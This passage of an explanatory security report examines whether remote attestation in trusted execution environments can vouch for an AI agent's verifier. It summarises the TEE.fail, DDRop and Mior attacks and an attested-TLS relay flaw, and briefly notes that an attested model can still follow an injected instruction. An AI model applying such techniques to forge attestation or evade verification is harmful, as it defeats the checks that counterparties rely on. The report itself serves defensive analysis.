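A correct verifier is useful only if it is the program that runs. The toner shop might claim that its agent uses a well-tested verifier, and the office would have no way to check. Remote attestation offers evidence of which software a machine is running, in the form of a signed statement rooted in hardware. Zhou suggested it as an alternative to replaying a model's outputs.

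It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program or a whole virtual machine from the computer's other software. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates the roles of running the chip, securing the chip and controlling the data. A cloud company can run a customer's program without seeing the program's data, and the TEE can sign a statement that it ran the program the customer wanted.

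The process has three steps:

1. When the protected machine starts, trusted firmware hashes the software it loads. This digest is the measurement.
2. The office sends a random number, and the hardware signs a report containing the measurement and that number. A certificate links the signing key to the chipmaker.
3. The office's verifier checks the signature, follows the certificate to the chipmaker's public key and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

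The expected value has to come from someone, usually the software's publisher. NVIDIA runs a service that supplies such values for its graphics processors.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

An attestation measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is free of faults. A server with the vulnerable version of ruby-saml would match the expected measurement for that version exactly. NVIDIA describes attestation as confirming that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended", but a matching measurement doesn't establish the last of these.

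The measurement also doesn't show how a language model will behave. If it covers the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the office knows which model the shop uses. But user requests and web pages reach the model after the measurement, and the right model can still follow an injected instruction or recommend the wrong toner.

The office may be talking to a different machine from the one it checked. Attested TLS combines an attestation report with an encrypted web connection. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarised research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker could redirect the connection so that the client verified a genuine machine's report but encrypted its data for a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and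 none prevented this. Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems. As with ruby-saml, both checks succeeded but applied to different things.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company showed that they could forge the reports themselves. Their device, described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), sits between a server's processor and a memory module and records the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000 in mostly second-hand parts. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

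The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data in the same place in memory to the same result, so an observer who can't decrypt anything can still recognise a value that comes up again. By watching the processor make a signature, the team could work out the signing key. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier encryption for personal computers was stronger but protected only 512 megabytes of memory, whereas the server version covers up to a terabyte.

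The results differed between the three companies' products:

| Product | Result |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | The team extracted a key that certifies attestation keys, and could then sign any report on any computer |
| NVIDIA Confidential Computing | The team forged the Intel report and presented a graphics processor's report from another computer as its own |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The team extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine |

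The Intel key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. The team did not need NVIDIA's signing key, because nothing tied the graphics processor's report to the right computer. The AMD attack exposed an application's secrets, but the team does not claim in its summary to have forged an AMD report. One of the applications attacked, a front end for a language model, passed attestation while running without any protection.

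The chipmakers did not treat this as a fault in their products. Intel's 28 October announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD planned no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day. NVIDIA acknowledged the issue and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

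A vendor may still fix an attack that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different physical attack that AMD also considered out of scope. But Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory connection to remain possible.

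The exclusion is reasonable for a customer who rents a server in a guarded data centre, but much less so for two agents that trade with each other. The toner shop may run its agent on a server in its back room, and then the shop, which is the party the office wants to check, has all the physical access it needs. Chuang and colleagues point out the same mismatch in blockchain networks that admit any computer with a valid report, wherever it is.

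### Forged reports without a stolen key

In September 2026 a second team, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), showed in *DDRop* that an attacker can get a false report from genuine hardware without learning any key. Their device costs $159 in parts and blocks selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The old data decrypts correctly because the encryption does not show when the processor wrote it.

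On Intel TDX, the team started a virtual machine of its own and replaced the recorded measurement with that of a trusted machine. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. The attack worked even in TDX's stronger protection mode. Installing the device requires brief physical access to the server, and the rest of the attack runs in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre staff, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get that access.

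In the error account, a TEE.fail report counts as a forged message (q) because someone other than the key's rightful owner signed it, while a DDRop report counts as a genuine but false message (f).

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that earlier devices for this type of memory could only observe traffic. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's processors was more limited, that both chipmakers again consider the attack outside their threat models, and that no simple software patch is possible.

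That answer does not cover *Mior* (2026), an attack on AMD SEV-SNP that needs no added hardware. It lets the attacker read and change a protected machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, reports that the attacker must control the server's hypervisor (the program that runs its virtual machines) and its BIOS (the firmware that starts it). A cloud operator controls both, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say that TEEs are normally assumed to face an attacker with this control. The researchers have demonstrated Mior only in the laboratory.

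Since TEE.fail, some operators of TEE networks have begun checking a processor's location or accepting only particular processors. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes a more general mechanism from Intel. A data-centre operator would sign a statement that it controls a specific processor, and the office could require this statement from an operator it knows. This would exclude the server in the shop's back room, but not a dishonest operator. Intel had not released the tools when the post appeared.

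In October 2026 Intel announced that it would drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX. It said improved attestation would follow but gave no date. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* names the growth of AI agents as one reason for the strategy and notes that Intel did not cite security concerns.

### What vouches for the checker

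If the toner office uses a verifier on someone else's server, each thing it relies on needs something else to vouch for it:

| The office relies on | Something that vouches for it |
|---|---|
| The shop's authorisation | The verifier |
| The verifier | The measurement in an attestation report |
| The report | A key in the processor, certified by the chipmaker |
| The processor | The operator's statement that it is in safe hands |
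| The expected measurement | Whoever compiled the verifier from its source code |

The office could also demand evidence for each entry in the right-hand column, but it would never finish. Even processors contain verifiers that can be wrong. According to an AMD notice passed on by the server maker MiTAC Computing, researchers exploited a weakness in AMD's signature check to falsify signatures on updates to microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. The attack required administrator rights, and AMD knew of no real-world attacks that used it.

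An office that runs the verifier on its own computer needs no attestation report for it, but still has to decide which code to accept. Developers can make that decision safer in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption.

A small verifier is easier to read in full. It might accept only one format and use one parser. GitHub suggests replacing SAML with a simpler way to carry a signed username. A small verifier helps only if nothing outside it affects the decision. If the ordering program opens the original file again, the office also relies on that program's parser.

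To guard against a fault in one implementation, an agent can use two independent ones and act only if both return the same data. Each program does the whole check from the same bytes, whereas in ruby-saml each parser did part of one check. Suppose each program has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that lets a certain forgery through. If the faults are independent, the chance that both programs let it through is 0.01 per cent. If a fifth of such faults come from a mistake in the specification that both developers followed, the chance is about 0.2 per cent. The second program also increases the number of genuine files refused. If each program wrongly refuses 1 per cent of them for unrelated reasons, the pair refuses about 2 per cent.

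Shared test cases let every developer check for mistakes that others have already made. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) reports running one such collection, Wycheproof, on the security processor that AMD's protection depends on. The review also found that a function for verifying signatures could write outside its own memory. Test cases are useful only if the next fault resembles a known one. After an earlier bypass in 2024, ruby-saml's developers added a check against duplicate identifiers, but the attacks discovered in November 2024 got past it. Fuzzers, which are programs that generate many unusual inputs, depend less on past mistakes, and GitHub's researcher found one of the differences between the parsers with the help of one.

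A formal proof can cover every input. The developer describes the program or protocol mathematically, states a property and uses software to check that the property always holds. The standards group working on attested connections now includes such proofs in its process. A proof is useful only if the description matches the real code and hardware and the developer chose the right property. If a proof about TDX's firmware assumed that memory always returns the last value written to it, the proof would be correct and DDRop would still work.

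With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same bytes, so an outsider can calculate the expected measurement without relying on the publisher. Cloud providers do not yet offer this for much of the software under a protected machine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes its firmware file and signs the measurement but keeps the source code private. Microsoft has published the source code of a comparable layer, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version came from it. Only one component of the protection system in NVIDIA's graphics processors is open source, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) relies partly on informed guesses about the rest. Even a reproducible build helps only if somebody reads the source code and the compiler adds no code of its own.
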